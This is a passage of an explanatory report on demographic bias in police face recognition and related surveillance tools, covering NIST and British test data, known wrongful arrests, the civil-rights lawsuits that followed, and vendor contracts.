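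The numbers below are invented. They describe two groups of equal size that commit the same amount of crime. None of the suspects is in the gallery, and every false match is to someone in the suspect's own group.

| Step | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for suspects from the group | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 times |
| Photos of the group in the gallery | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 times |
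| False match rate | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 times |
| **Expected false matches** | 100 | 600 | 6 times |
| Share of these that lead to an arrest | 10% | 13% | 1.3 times |
| **Wrongful arrests** | 10 | 78 | 7.8 times |
| Share of these arrests made at gunpoint | 20% | 26% | 1.3 times |
| **Wrongful arrests at gunpoint** | 2 | About 20 | About 10 times |

No single step more than doubles group B's risk, but the group ends up with ten times as many wrongful arrests at gunpoint. If the vendor made the false match rates equal, group B would still have five times as many. Disparities can also offset each other. A group with few photos in the gallery gets few false matches, even if the software often confuses its members.

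### False match rates by race, sex and age

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the study that established that face recognition software misidentifies some groups more than others, is now seven years old. It tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photos from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. In US mugshots, they were highest for Native Americans and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

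The software's failures to recognize the same person in two photos varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

One likely cause of these differences is the photos that developers use to train the software. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group may not learn what distinguishes its members, so it gives high similarity scores to photos of different people in that group. Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone, so they produce more false matches for that group.

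The most recent detailed figures are from March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* averages the results of the ten best algorithms in NIST's test of one-to-one comparisons:

| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| People born in West Africa and in Eastern Europe | About 23 to 1 |
| Women and men | About 4.6 to 1 |
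| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | About 2.9 to 1 |

These gaps also compound across region, sex and age. The top algorithm falsely matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, but only about one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each pair consists of two strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. That makes the test harder than comparing random people, but also more like a police search, where the top candidates tend to resemble the suspect.

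The most extreme ratios are the least certain. NIST has fewer photos of narrow groups such as West African women over 65, and some false matches may be two photos of the same person, one of them labeled with the wrong name. Cameras and lighting may also differ between countries. Region of birth is an imperfect substitute for race, so the ratio of 23 to 1 is not an estimate for Black and white Americans. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap in practice is about 1.5 to 1. He has an interest in reporting a low figure, but he may have seen data that outsiders have not.

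NIST tests searches separately, using a gallery of 727,975 border photos. In its December 2025 examples, one algorithm's false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the gallery has more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women.

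All these tests use fairly good photos. NIST says that poor images may widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm. The Federation of American Scientists cites some evidence that gaps grow as the task gets harder, which would mean larger gaps in searches that use surveillance stills.

Before 2019, much of the debate about biased face recognition relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. Those studies found poor accuracy for Black women, but Grother and colleagues point out that they did not test face recognition. Later tests of face recognition also found an accuracy gap.

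### Britain's tests of its police software

British police forces compare probe images with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the database's search software, made by Cognitec. Unlike most American evidence, the test covered the version police were using.

The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. ("Asian" mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.) To measure false positives, the laboratory ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery and counted how many returned someone.

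| Threshold | Right person found, when in the gallery | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

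At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was about 140 times as high for Black people as for white people. This ratio is very uncertain because the rate for white people seems to be based on a single false positive (its standard error is as large as the rate itself). At 0.7, the ratio was only about four, but the software returned the wrong person in half of the searches for Black volunteers. Because the ratio was smaller at the threshold that produced more errors, quoting it without the threshold is misleading.

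At 0.8, Black women accounted for most of the errors among Black volunteers, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. The rate also differed by age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people aged 42 and over.

A false match harms the person in the gallery, not the person in the probe image. So the laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of the candidate list if police searched for people from each group in proportion to that group's share of arrests.

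| Group | Share of searches | Share of top candidates, no threshold | Share of top candidates, threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Asian men make up 7% of the searches but 27% of the false matches above the threshold. Their share of false matches in actual use is probably lower, because the test gallery held as many Asian men as white men. A real gallery with a larger share of white men would contain more men whom the software could mistake for a white suspect.

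The choice of whom to search for had an even larger effect. When the laboratory assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the false matches above the threshold and white men 4%. When it assumed searches in proportion to arrests, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%.

In searches without a threshold, the software returns the same number of people whatever their scores, so in 2019 Grother and colleagues called gaps in false match rates "immaterial" in such searches. But the table shows that Asian men still appear at the top of the list more often than their share of searches would suggest. Higher scores can also make a false match more convincing to a detective who sees them.

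Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the forces knew about the bias when they chose these settings. The forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to use the biased one. The laboratory's table shows that raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated every false positive but reduced the share of searches that found the right person from 99.0% to 91.9%. That share would probably fall further with poor images.

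The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

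Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said in response to the test that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Soon afterward, the arrest of Alvi Choudhury became public. His lawyer, Gould, gives this account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

While Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes, a search of the national database matched a security camera still to Choudhury, who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. Hampshire police arrested him at Thames Valley's request. He spent almost ten hours in custody before officers came to interview him, saw him, and quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture.

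Choudhury's photo was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before. An innocent person whose photo stays in the database after a mistaken arrest can be falsely matched in later searches. If police wrongly arrest members of one group more often, that group will also face this risk more often.

Gould connects Choudhury's arrest to the test results, in which the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.3% for Asian men and zero for white men. But he gives no score or threshold for this search. A search for an Asian suspect will usually return Asian men, so software with the same false positive rate for every race could also have picked Choudhury. Choudhury blamed the investigating officer, who he assumed had seen "a brown person with curly hair" and decided to arrest him. Guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, already told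 officers to treat a match as only an investigative lead.

### How small the gap is in the best software

Defenders of face recognition say the evidence of bias is out of date. Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, attributes most of the disparities to a couple of technical problems that recent improvements have addressed. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that error rates can differ by a large ratio and still be tiny. It gives the example of an algorithm that missed true matches four times as often for people from Somalia as for people from El Salvador, but whose miss rate for Somalis was only 0.63%.

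ITIF is right that a ratio can make a rare error look common. But its example concerns missed matches, which do not send police to an innocent person. Even a tiny false match rate can produce many false matches in a large gallery.

The best evidence for the defenders is a second British test. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to the AI Incident Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the photos from the Cognitec test, the new algorithm found the right person every time and made no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false positive, the only statistically significant gap was between age groups.

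This is a large improvement, and it shows that a police force can get much fairer software by changing vendors. However, the volunteers' photos were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while King estimated 17 to 20 for the probe image in the Robert Williams case. The national database is about 100 times the size of the test gallery. Even if the software made no errors in about 3,900 searches, its actual false positive rate could be around 0.08%, which might rise to several percent in the full database. The test can't show whether those errors would affect every group equally.

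Some American police may use equally good software, but no public record shows which algorithm and threshold each department uses. Clearview AI is among the most widely used vendors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NIST's tests are voluntary. Some developers have greatly reduced the gap since 2018, while others have left it unchanged or widened it. Agencies can also keep old software for years, as the Michigan State Police did before the Robert Williams search.

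### Whom police search for

Detroit is unusual in publishing the race of the people it searches for. According to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) and the news site BridgeDetroit, police ran nine searches in the year to December 28, all for Black males. The searches included three in murder cases, three in aggravated assault cases and two in robbery cases. Only one of the nine produced a lead.

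These searches show how little fairer software could do in Detroit. False matches tend to resemble the suspect, so nearly all the errors from these searches would fall on Black men even if the algorithm treated every group alike. The searches don't show that the police chose whom to search for on the basis of race. Slightly more than three-quarters of Detroit's residents are Black, so nine people picked at random would all be Black about one time in ten.

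Running fewer searches reduces the risk of misidentification for everyone. Detroit police made 115 search requests in 2020, about 13 times as many as in 2025, and 60% of the 2020 requests produced a possible match.

*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared US cities and found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates where police used face recognition. The technology may have increased the gap, but cities that adopt it may also differ in ways the study could not fully account for. The study counted all arrests, most of which may have been of the right person, so it does not measure how often innocent people are arrested.

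### Where sensors and patrols go

Gunshot detectors do not identify anyone, so their racial disparities depend mostly on where cities install them. WIRED's *Here Are the Secret Locations of ShotSpotter Gunfire Sensors* (Mehrotra and Scott, 2024) analyzed a leaked list of sensor locations. About 70% of residents of neighborhoods with at least one sensor were Black or Latino, and the average household income was roughly $50,000.

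Cities say they put gunshot sensors where shootings are most common, and Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be shot. The placement may therefore be reasonable, but it also concentrates false alarms in those neighborhoods. If sensors send 1,000 alerts a year from one neighborhood and none from another, only residents of the first risk being stopped because of a false alert, even if a firework is equally likely to set off the sensors in both places.

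The Markup and Gizmodo found in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that the crime prediction software PredPol mostly sent police to neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. The randomized trial in Los Angeles is stronger evidence on arrests. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers used the software's map and days when they used an analyst's. This suggests that the software was no more biased than the analyst it replaced, but both relied on crime records, so they could share a bias.

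Lists that score people depend even more on past policing, because the scores often count arrests. Kunichoff and Sier reported in *The Contradictions of Chicago Police's Secretive List* (2017) that more than half of Chicago's Black men in their twenties had a score.

### The known wrongful arrests

As of spring 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine as of that March. Adding Jalil Richardson, whose charges prosecutors in Jacksonville dropped in May, brings Yu and Wessler's count to 15.

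| Race | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Nijeer Parks, Michael Oliver, Robert Williams, Christopher Gatlin, Alonzo Sawyer, Randal Quran Reid, Trevis Williams | Porcha Woodruff |
| White | None clearly documented | Kimberlee Williams, Angela Lipps |
| Not clearly documented | Jason Killinger, Robert Dillon, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Beau Burgess, Jalil Richardson | None |

Eight of the ten people whose race is clearly documented are Black. Yu and Wessler refer to Kimberlee Williams "and other white people", so at least one of the five men in the last row must be white. Black people therefore make up between 53% and 80% of the full list, compared with about 14% of the US population.

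The table gives some reason to think that whom police search for matters more than the software, at least for sex. The best algorithms falsely match women several times as often as men, yet only three of the 15 people are women, most likely because most suspects in police searches are men. The same could be true of race, but the table can't confirm it, because higher software error rates and frequent searches would both raise the number of Black people misidentified.

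White people appear mostly among the recently publicized cases. These include Kimberlee Williams's case, which became public only in 2026, although her 2021 arrest was the fourth on the list by date. Apart from hers, the seven earliest arrests were all of Black people. Of the seven people arrested since then, only Trevis Williams is clearly documented as Black.

This shift could have several causes. Newer software may have a smaller racial gap in errors. Police may be searching galleries of driver's licenses and internet photos more often, which include many people they have never arrested. Or reporters and lawyers may have become better at finding cases of every kind. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

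### What a list without a denominator can show

To compare the risk for two groups, we would need to know how many searches police ran for each. For wrongful arrests, the warning that Mengesha and colleagues give about incident counts can be written as:

known cases = searches × wrongful arrests per search × share of cases that become public

The list of known wrongful arrests cannot show whether searches for Black suspects are more likely to end in one without data on how many searches were for Black suspects. If 80% of searches were for Black suspects, and every search carried the same risk of a wrongful arrest and the same chance of publicity, about 80% of the known cases would involve Black people, even with unbiased software, witnesses and officers. If only 40% of searches were for Black suspects, the same list would mean that a search for a Black suspect was six times as likely to end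 in a known wrongful arrest.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that names the people at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the harm itself and the period. For face searches, the question could be how many people police wrongly arrest each year among those they investigate after a match. The United States has no national count of these investigations or wrongful arrests. Under the framework, analysts would therefore first combine partial sources, then ask experts for a plausible range. They would decline to give an estimate only if that range spanned more than a factor of 100 or the experts could not agree.

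The partial counts available don't help much. New York police made 2,878 arrests after face searches in the first five years of using the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the national list includes one wrongful arrest in the city, that of Trevis Williams. These two figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Williams was arrested years after that period and other errors may never have become public. If 1% of the 2,878 arrests were wrong, there would have been about 29 wrongful arrests in one city, nearly twice as many as on the national list.

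Lawsuits and press coverage also affect who gets on the list. A lawyer is more likely to take a case with a solid alibi, a long detention and documents showing that police used a face search. Someone released after a few hours has less reason to sue, and someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail is unlikely to appear on the list. The ACLU represented three of the 15 people, so one organization's choice of clients noticeably affects the list.

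It is hard to say which way this skews the racial pattern. Early reporting focused on bias against Black people, which may have made their cases easier to publicize. But Lipps, a white grandmother, received more attention than many of the Black men misidentified before her. Many Black people who cannot afford a lawyer, or whose criminal records make them less sympathetic to the public, may be missing from the list.

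Location also matters, because three of the eight Black people were arrested in Detroit, where nearly all suspects in face searches may be Black and where lawsuits have forced the police to disclose a lot. Outside Detroit, five of the seven people whose race is clearly documented are Black.

The list is still good evidence that wrongful arrests happen in many places and to people of different races, and it shows which checks failed. But it can't establish how much more dangerous a face search is for a Black person than for a white person.

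### Where the evidence is thin

The plate reader error figures from Los Angeles and Roseville are not broken down by race. One of the few local figures comes from Oak Park, Illinois, where the campaign group Freedom to Thrive reported that 84% of the drivers police stopped after Flock alerts were Black, compared with about a fifth of the village's residents. That figure is based on a small number of stops and includes correct alerts as well as mistakes. A camera reads a plate without regard to the driver's race, so any disparity in errors would have to come from where the cameras are, whose plates are on hot lists and how officers respond.

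**Latino people.** NIST's test of searches by region of birth covers East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, but not Latin America. American police also often record Latino people as white, which can hide a disparity.

**Asian people.** The British results are troubling for people of South Asian background, and NIST's for people from East Asia. Nobody on the American list is clearly documented as Asian, but that doesn't show the software is safe for them, since there may simply have been fewer police searches or fewer publicized cases.

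**Native Americans** had the highest false match rates in NIST's 2019 tests on US mugshots. NIST's later tests group people by country or region of birth, so they give no separate rate for Native Americans. The American list includes nobody who is clearly documented as Native American.

**Income.** Researchers have compared the incomes of neighborhoods with sensors or patrols, but have little evidence on the incomes of people police misidentify. Income probably matters more after the arrest than before it. A false match does not depend on wealth, but Lipps stayed in jail partly because she could not pay her bond. A wealthier person with the same false match might have gone home within days and never appeared in any count.

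## Who pays for the mistakes

Wrongly arrested people bear the losses from an error first, and they may wait years to recover any of them. Angela Lipps could not pay her bills from jail, and by the time she got out she had lost her home, her car and her dog. She is now suing for $10 million. If wrongly arrested people do get money, it nearly always comes from a city or county, and so from taxpayers. Police officers and the companies that make the tools seldom pay anything.

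### What an arrest costs

Lipps left jail in Fargo with four cents and no winter coat, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Fargo police dispute her claim that the authorities gave her nowhere to go and no warm clothing, O'Neal notes in *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*. Jalil Richardson lost his job and home during nearly three months in jail, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The ACLU says he also lost custody of his children.

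Even a short detention can be expensive. Robert Dillon spent one night in jail, but he had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to post bond, and he lost income until prosecutors dropped the case. His mugshot is still online. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, identified as Nick, who lost $45,000 after a botched investigation by the Jacksonville sheriff's officers. A court order also separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the authorities to erase the case from his record, but at least one police report survived.

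Dropping the charges does not repay people for what a wrongful arrest cost them. A bail bond company typically keeps its fee, about 10% of the bond, even if the defendant is innocent. State laws that compensate wrongly convicted people generally exclude anyone whose charges prosecutors dropped before trial, so these defendants usually have to sue to recover their losses.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

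Most of these lawsuits rely on Section 1983, an 1871 federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. To win, the plaintiff has to show that the officer lacked probable cause, judged by what the officer knew at the time, so being innocent is not enough. Judge Chad Readler (2024) applied this rule to Leslie Fisher, whom Michigan police arrested after finding marijuana growing in her garage. A state court dismissed all the charges against her, but she still lost her lawsuit because the officers had probable cause.

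A warrant makes the case harder. Prosecutors and judges are almost completely immune from such lawsuits, and the officer can point out that both approved the arrest. O'Neal raises this problem in Lipps's case. But the Supreme Court held in Malley v. Briggs (1986) that a judge's signature does not protect an officer who should have known that the application fell short of probable cause. It does not protect an officer who misled the judge either. Courts test that accusation in three steps, which come from Franks v. Delaware (1978):

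1. The plaintiff identifies a false statement or an omission, and shows that the officer made it knowingly or recklessly. Carelessness is not enough.
2. The court removes the false statements from the application and adds the missing facts.
3. The court asks whether the corrected application still shows probable cause.

An officer can therefore withhold something important and still win if the rest of the application was strong enough. In Dillon's case, a court would add the facts the detective allegedly left out, such as the restaurant manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer. It would then decide whether her choice of Dillon in the lineup still amounted to probable cause.

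Even an officer who violated the Constitution may not have to pay. *Qualified immunity* shields officials unless they broke law that was clearly established at the time, which usually means the Supreme Court or the regional appeals court had already ruled on very similar facts. This favors officers who use new tools such as face searches, on which few appeals courts have ruled. Plaintiffs reply that long-established law already bars officers from arresting people without probable cause or misleading a judge, whatever software they use.

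Cities have no qualified immunity, but a plaintiff suing one must meet a different test. Under Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), the plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely that the city employed the officer. Failing to train officers can count only if it amounts to *deliberate indifference*, meaning that city leaders had reason to know that poor training would lead to violations and did nothing.

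Courts usually look for a pattern of earlier violations as proof, so the first person a city's police wrongly arrest after a false match has a weaker claim than the next. Richardson, who was arrested after Dillon, could cite Dillon's arrest as a warning to the Jacksonville sheriff.

In a brief supporting Nijeer Parks, the ACLU (2024) accused officers of knowingly or recklessly withholding information from the warrant applications, and argued that qualified immunity does not cover such conduct. It also argued that Woodbridge Township was liable for failing to train its officers or adopt a policy on face searches.

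The same rules apply to plate readers, except that a brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion. In Green v. San Francisco (2014), police held a woman at gunpoint after a camera misread her plate and no officer checked it by eye. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

### The ruling in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested and jailed in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Osorio was not on Yu and Wessler's list, so at least 16 people are now known to have been wrongly arrested in the United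 States after a false match.

Osorio alleges that Kilmer identified him by face recognition alone and did not properly verify the result. According to the complaint, Florence police policy allows officers to use a match as a lead but not to establish who someone is. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

In early November 2026, U.S. District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. That point is the third step of the Franks test. Meredith denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

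Meredith did not find that Kilmer had broken the law. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the plaintiff could win if they were. Kilmer can still produce evidence that he checked more than Osorio alleges. He can raise qualified immunity again once both sides have gathered their evidence, or appeal Meredith's immunity decision before trial.

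The decision also does not bind other judges. Its effect would be much larger if the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld it. Officers in those four states would find it hard to argue that the rule was unclear. The rule would still apply only to uncorroborated matches, and courts would have to decide what counts as corroboration.

### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

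In Woodruff's case, Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which is also under the Sixth Circuit, ruled for the Detroit detective LaShauntia Oliver in August 2025. Levy decided the case at *summary judgment*, a later stage at which a plaintiff needs evidence, not just allegations. By then, the court listed Oliver as the only defendant, so Levy did not rule on whether Detroit had failed to train its officers.

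The carjacking victim had also picked Woodruff from a lineup, so Oliver had more evidence than the match. In the Sixth Circuit, an officer may generally treat an eyewitness's identification as probable cause unless there is an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. Levy found that Oliver was not immediately aware of any "exculpatory evidence" that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Levy did not consider Oliver's failure to mention Woodruff's tattoo reckless, so it did not meet the Franks test.

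Levy's ruling and Meredith's are therefore compatible. Together they give detectives an incentive to show a match to a witness before making an arrest. A detective who arrests someone on a match alone risks a lawsuit like Osorio's, while one who first shows the same lookalike to a witness may be as safe as Oliver. Yet the Notre Dame lineup experiment suggests that the witness's pick may add little evidence when the lookalike comes from a very large gallery.

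Legal scholars have proposed ways to close this gap. Fan (2025) argues for updating the probable cause standard for arrests that begin with data-driven identifications, and for telling defendants about those identifications before trial so they can challenge them. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes requiring warrants for face searches. Fan's proposal would address Woodruff's problem more directly. Warrants might reduce the number of searches, but a detective who got one could still show a witness a lookalike.

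Woodruff had asked for $25 million, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*. Detroit offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides did not agree. Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, said afterward that she planned to appeal.

### Lawsuits still in progress

Angela Lipps sued Fargo and the detective Lucas Heck in September 2026. She wants a jury trial and, in addition to the $10 million, punitive damages from Heck. The city has asked the judge to dismiss the case. The claim against Heck depends largely on whether he knowingly or recklessly failed to say that the match came from a fake ID. The claim against Fargo raises the newer question of whether a department can be deliberately indifferent because it had no policy on a tool it did not own but whose results it used. If Lipps wins, a jury would also have to decide how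 many of her 163 days in jail Fargo caused, since Tennessee may have held her partly over alleged probation violations.

**Robert Dillon** sued in June 2026. The amended complaint that the ACLU filed for him names Jacksonville Beach, its investigator Scott O'Connell, the Jacksonville sergeant James Walters and the Jacksonville sheriff. His case could decide whether a lineup pick protects an officer who allegedly withheld reasons to doubt the witness, and whether an officer who supplies a match, as Walters did, shares responsibility for what another department does with it.

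Dillon wants the court to order changes in police policy as well as damages. The policy changes may be difficult to win, because the Supreme Court held in Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983) that a past victim seeking such an order must show a real threat of suffering the same harm again. A settlement can include policy changes without that proof, as Robert Williams's did.

Jason Killinger is suing over his arrest in Reno, where police held him for hours because of a match from a private system. Burt writes that the police department's liability depends on training. The case could therefore show whether cities must train officers to question matches from a company's system as well as those from the department's own software.

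Any of these cases could still settle. The plaintiff would then get money, but no court would answer the legal question, and the next officer could still argue that the law was not clearly established.

### Known payments

The table covers finished cases and those whose outcome is unclear. It includes the plate reader and gunshot detector cases with a known payment.

| Person | Tool | Outcome | Payment |
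|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Face search | Settled with Detroit, 2024 | $300,000 |
| Michael Oliver | Face search | Settled | Not clearly documented |
| Nijeer Parks | Face search | Not clearly documented | Not clearly documented |
| Randal Quran Reid | Face search | Not clearly documented | Not clearly documented |
| Porcha Woodruff | Face search | Lost in 2025, appeal planned | None |
| Brandon Upchurch | Plate reader | Settled | $35,000 |
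| The family stopped in Aurora, Colorado | Plate reader | Settled with Aurora, 2024 | $1.9 million |
| Michael Williams | Gunshot detector | Settled with Chicago, 2026 | $500,000 |

Insurance Journal and the Michigan Chronicle report the same sum for Robert Williams. The figure for Upchurch is less certain because it comes from one press account. Oliver's case settled sometime after March 2023, when the defendants asked for summary judgment, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Fortune (2023) reported that Reid sued in September 2023 over a Louisiana detective's use of face recognition.

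The payments have little to do with how long someone spent in jail. Robert Williams received about $10,000 for each of his 30 hours in custody, while Michael Williams received roughly $60 an hour for nearly 11 months. The strength of the evidence and how badly a city wants to avoid a trial matter more. Police in Aurora had forced children to lie face down on hot pavement, and a jury might well have awarded far more than their time in custody would suggest.

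Officers rarely pay damages themselves, because cities usually agree to cover them. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz studied civil rights cases against 81 American police agencies and found that officers had personally paid about 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received, equivalent to $60 of a $300,000 settlement. Her data end in 2011 and include police misconduct of every kind, but cities still commonly pay officers' damages.

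A payment of this size also puts little financial pressure on a large city. Detroit's $300,000 comes to less than 50 cents per resident. In many cities the money comes from the general budget, not the police department's, so the police may pay nothing for an error that caused someone to lose their home.

### Vendors' contracts and disclaimers

A city that pays for an error can seldom recover much from the vendor. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap the vendor's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a city pays $50,000 a year for a tool and then pays $300,000 to someone police arrested because of it. Under such a cap, the city could recover at most $50,000, and only if it showed that the vendor broke the contract.

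Vendors also attach warnings to the results. Clearview AI puts a disclaimer on its search results, according to the ACLU of Ohio's account of a Cleveland murder case. Police in that case did not tell the judge about the search when they applied for a warrant. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argues that the court was right to exclude the resulting evidence because the detective had made false statements intentionally or recklessly. A disclaimer can strengthen this kind of argument, because a detective who has read one can't easily claim to have mistaken a match for an identification.

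The contract binds the city but not the person arrested, who never signed it. That person would still have trouble suing the vendor. Section 1983 mostly covers government officials, so the claim would usually have to rely on state law about negligence or defective products. The vendor would then argue that the police caused the arrest by ignoring its warning.

Vendors have a reasonable case for leaving responsibility with the police. Police choose the probe image and the match threshold, and only they know what the other evidence shows. A candidate list is supposed to contain possible matches, so an innocent person's photo on it is not a defect in the way a failed brake is. If vendors had to pay for every resulting wrongful arrest, they might raise prices or stop selling tools that help solve crimes.

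A company that runs a face recognition search itself can't say that it only supplied software. It has done part of the investigation when it picks the image and gives police a name. Fan describes Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., whom a company's program wrongly matched to an armed robber. Murphy sued the retailers involved.

The vendors' argument is also weaker when the error comes from their own choices. SoundThinking's contract with Chicago did at least warn about gunfire inside vehicles, the weak point in the case against Michael Williams. But Flock designed its system to send alerts for partial plates, which is how a typing error in California led police to Joel Feder in Minnesota. Flock can also see errors across thousands of customers, while each city sees only its own. A city with enough bargaining power could ask the vendor to cover the cost of misread plates, while the city remains responsible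 for its own hot list and its officers' decisions.

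## Local rules on these tools and whether they are followed

A city has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs the contract. Yet some police departments have started using a tool before anyone measured how often it was wrong or wrote rules for how officers could use its results.

### How police buy the tools

In 2018 Orlando police ran a trial of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, hoping to scan faces through more than 100 street cameras. City leaders had by then been experimenting for months "with little scrutiny", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Under Orlando's Real-Time Surveillance Partnership With Amazon, Everyone's A Suspect* (2018). An Amazon employee wrote of the early results in an email: "We have had positive hits, and some missed faces." That line, quoted in Biometric Update's *Documents suggest Orlando Police facial recognition pilot training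 and communication inadequate*, doesn't include an error rate, the number of faces checked, or whether the software ever flagged the wrong person.

Detroit bought face recognition software in 2017 for $1 million, and its police used it for nearly two years without a policy, BridgeDetroit reports. The city had spent almost $2.4 million on the technology by 2022.

A city council has less reason to ask what a tool gets wrong when it isn't spending its own money. Federal grants paid for Chicago's predictive models, and homeowners' donations paid for some of the plate readers in Los Angeles.

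Vendors and contracts often emphasize figures that don't measure false alarms. Flock advertises the share of passing plates its cameras capture, and New York's performance standard for ShotSpotter counted missed gunfire but not false alerts. Roseville, California, learned how often its Flock alerts were misreads because its police reviewed them. A department could run a similar test before it buys. For a face search, it could use stills from closed cases, include some people known not to be in the gallery, and count how often the software returns a candidate for them anyway. It could also write a duty to report errors into the contract.

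### Orlando's policy and the arrest of Beau Burgess

Orlando police now use FACES, the statewide face search that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs, under a written policy. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group, quotes the policy's main rule, which is that officers must act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely the results" of a search. A result is an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest.

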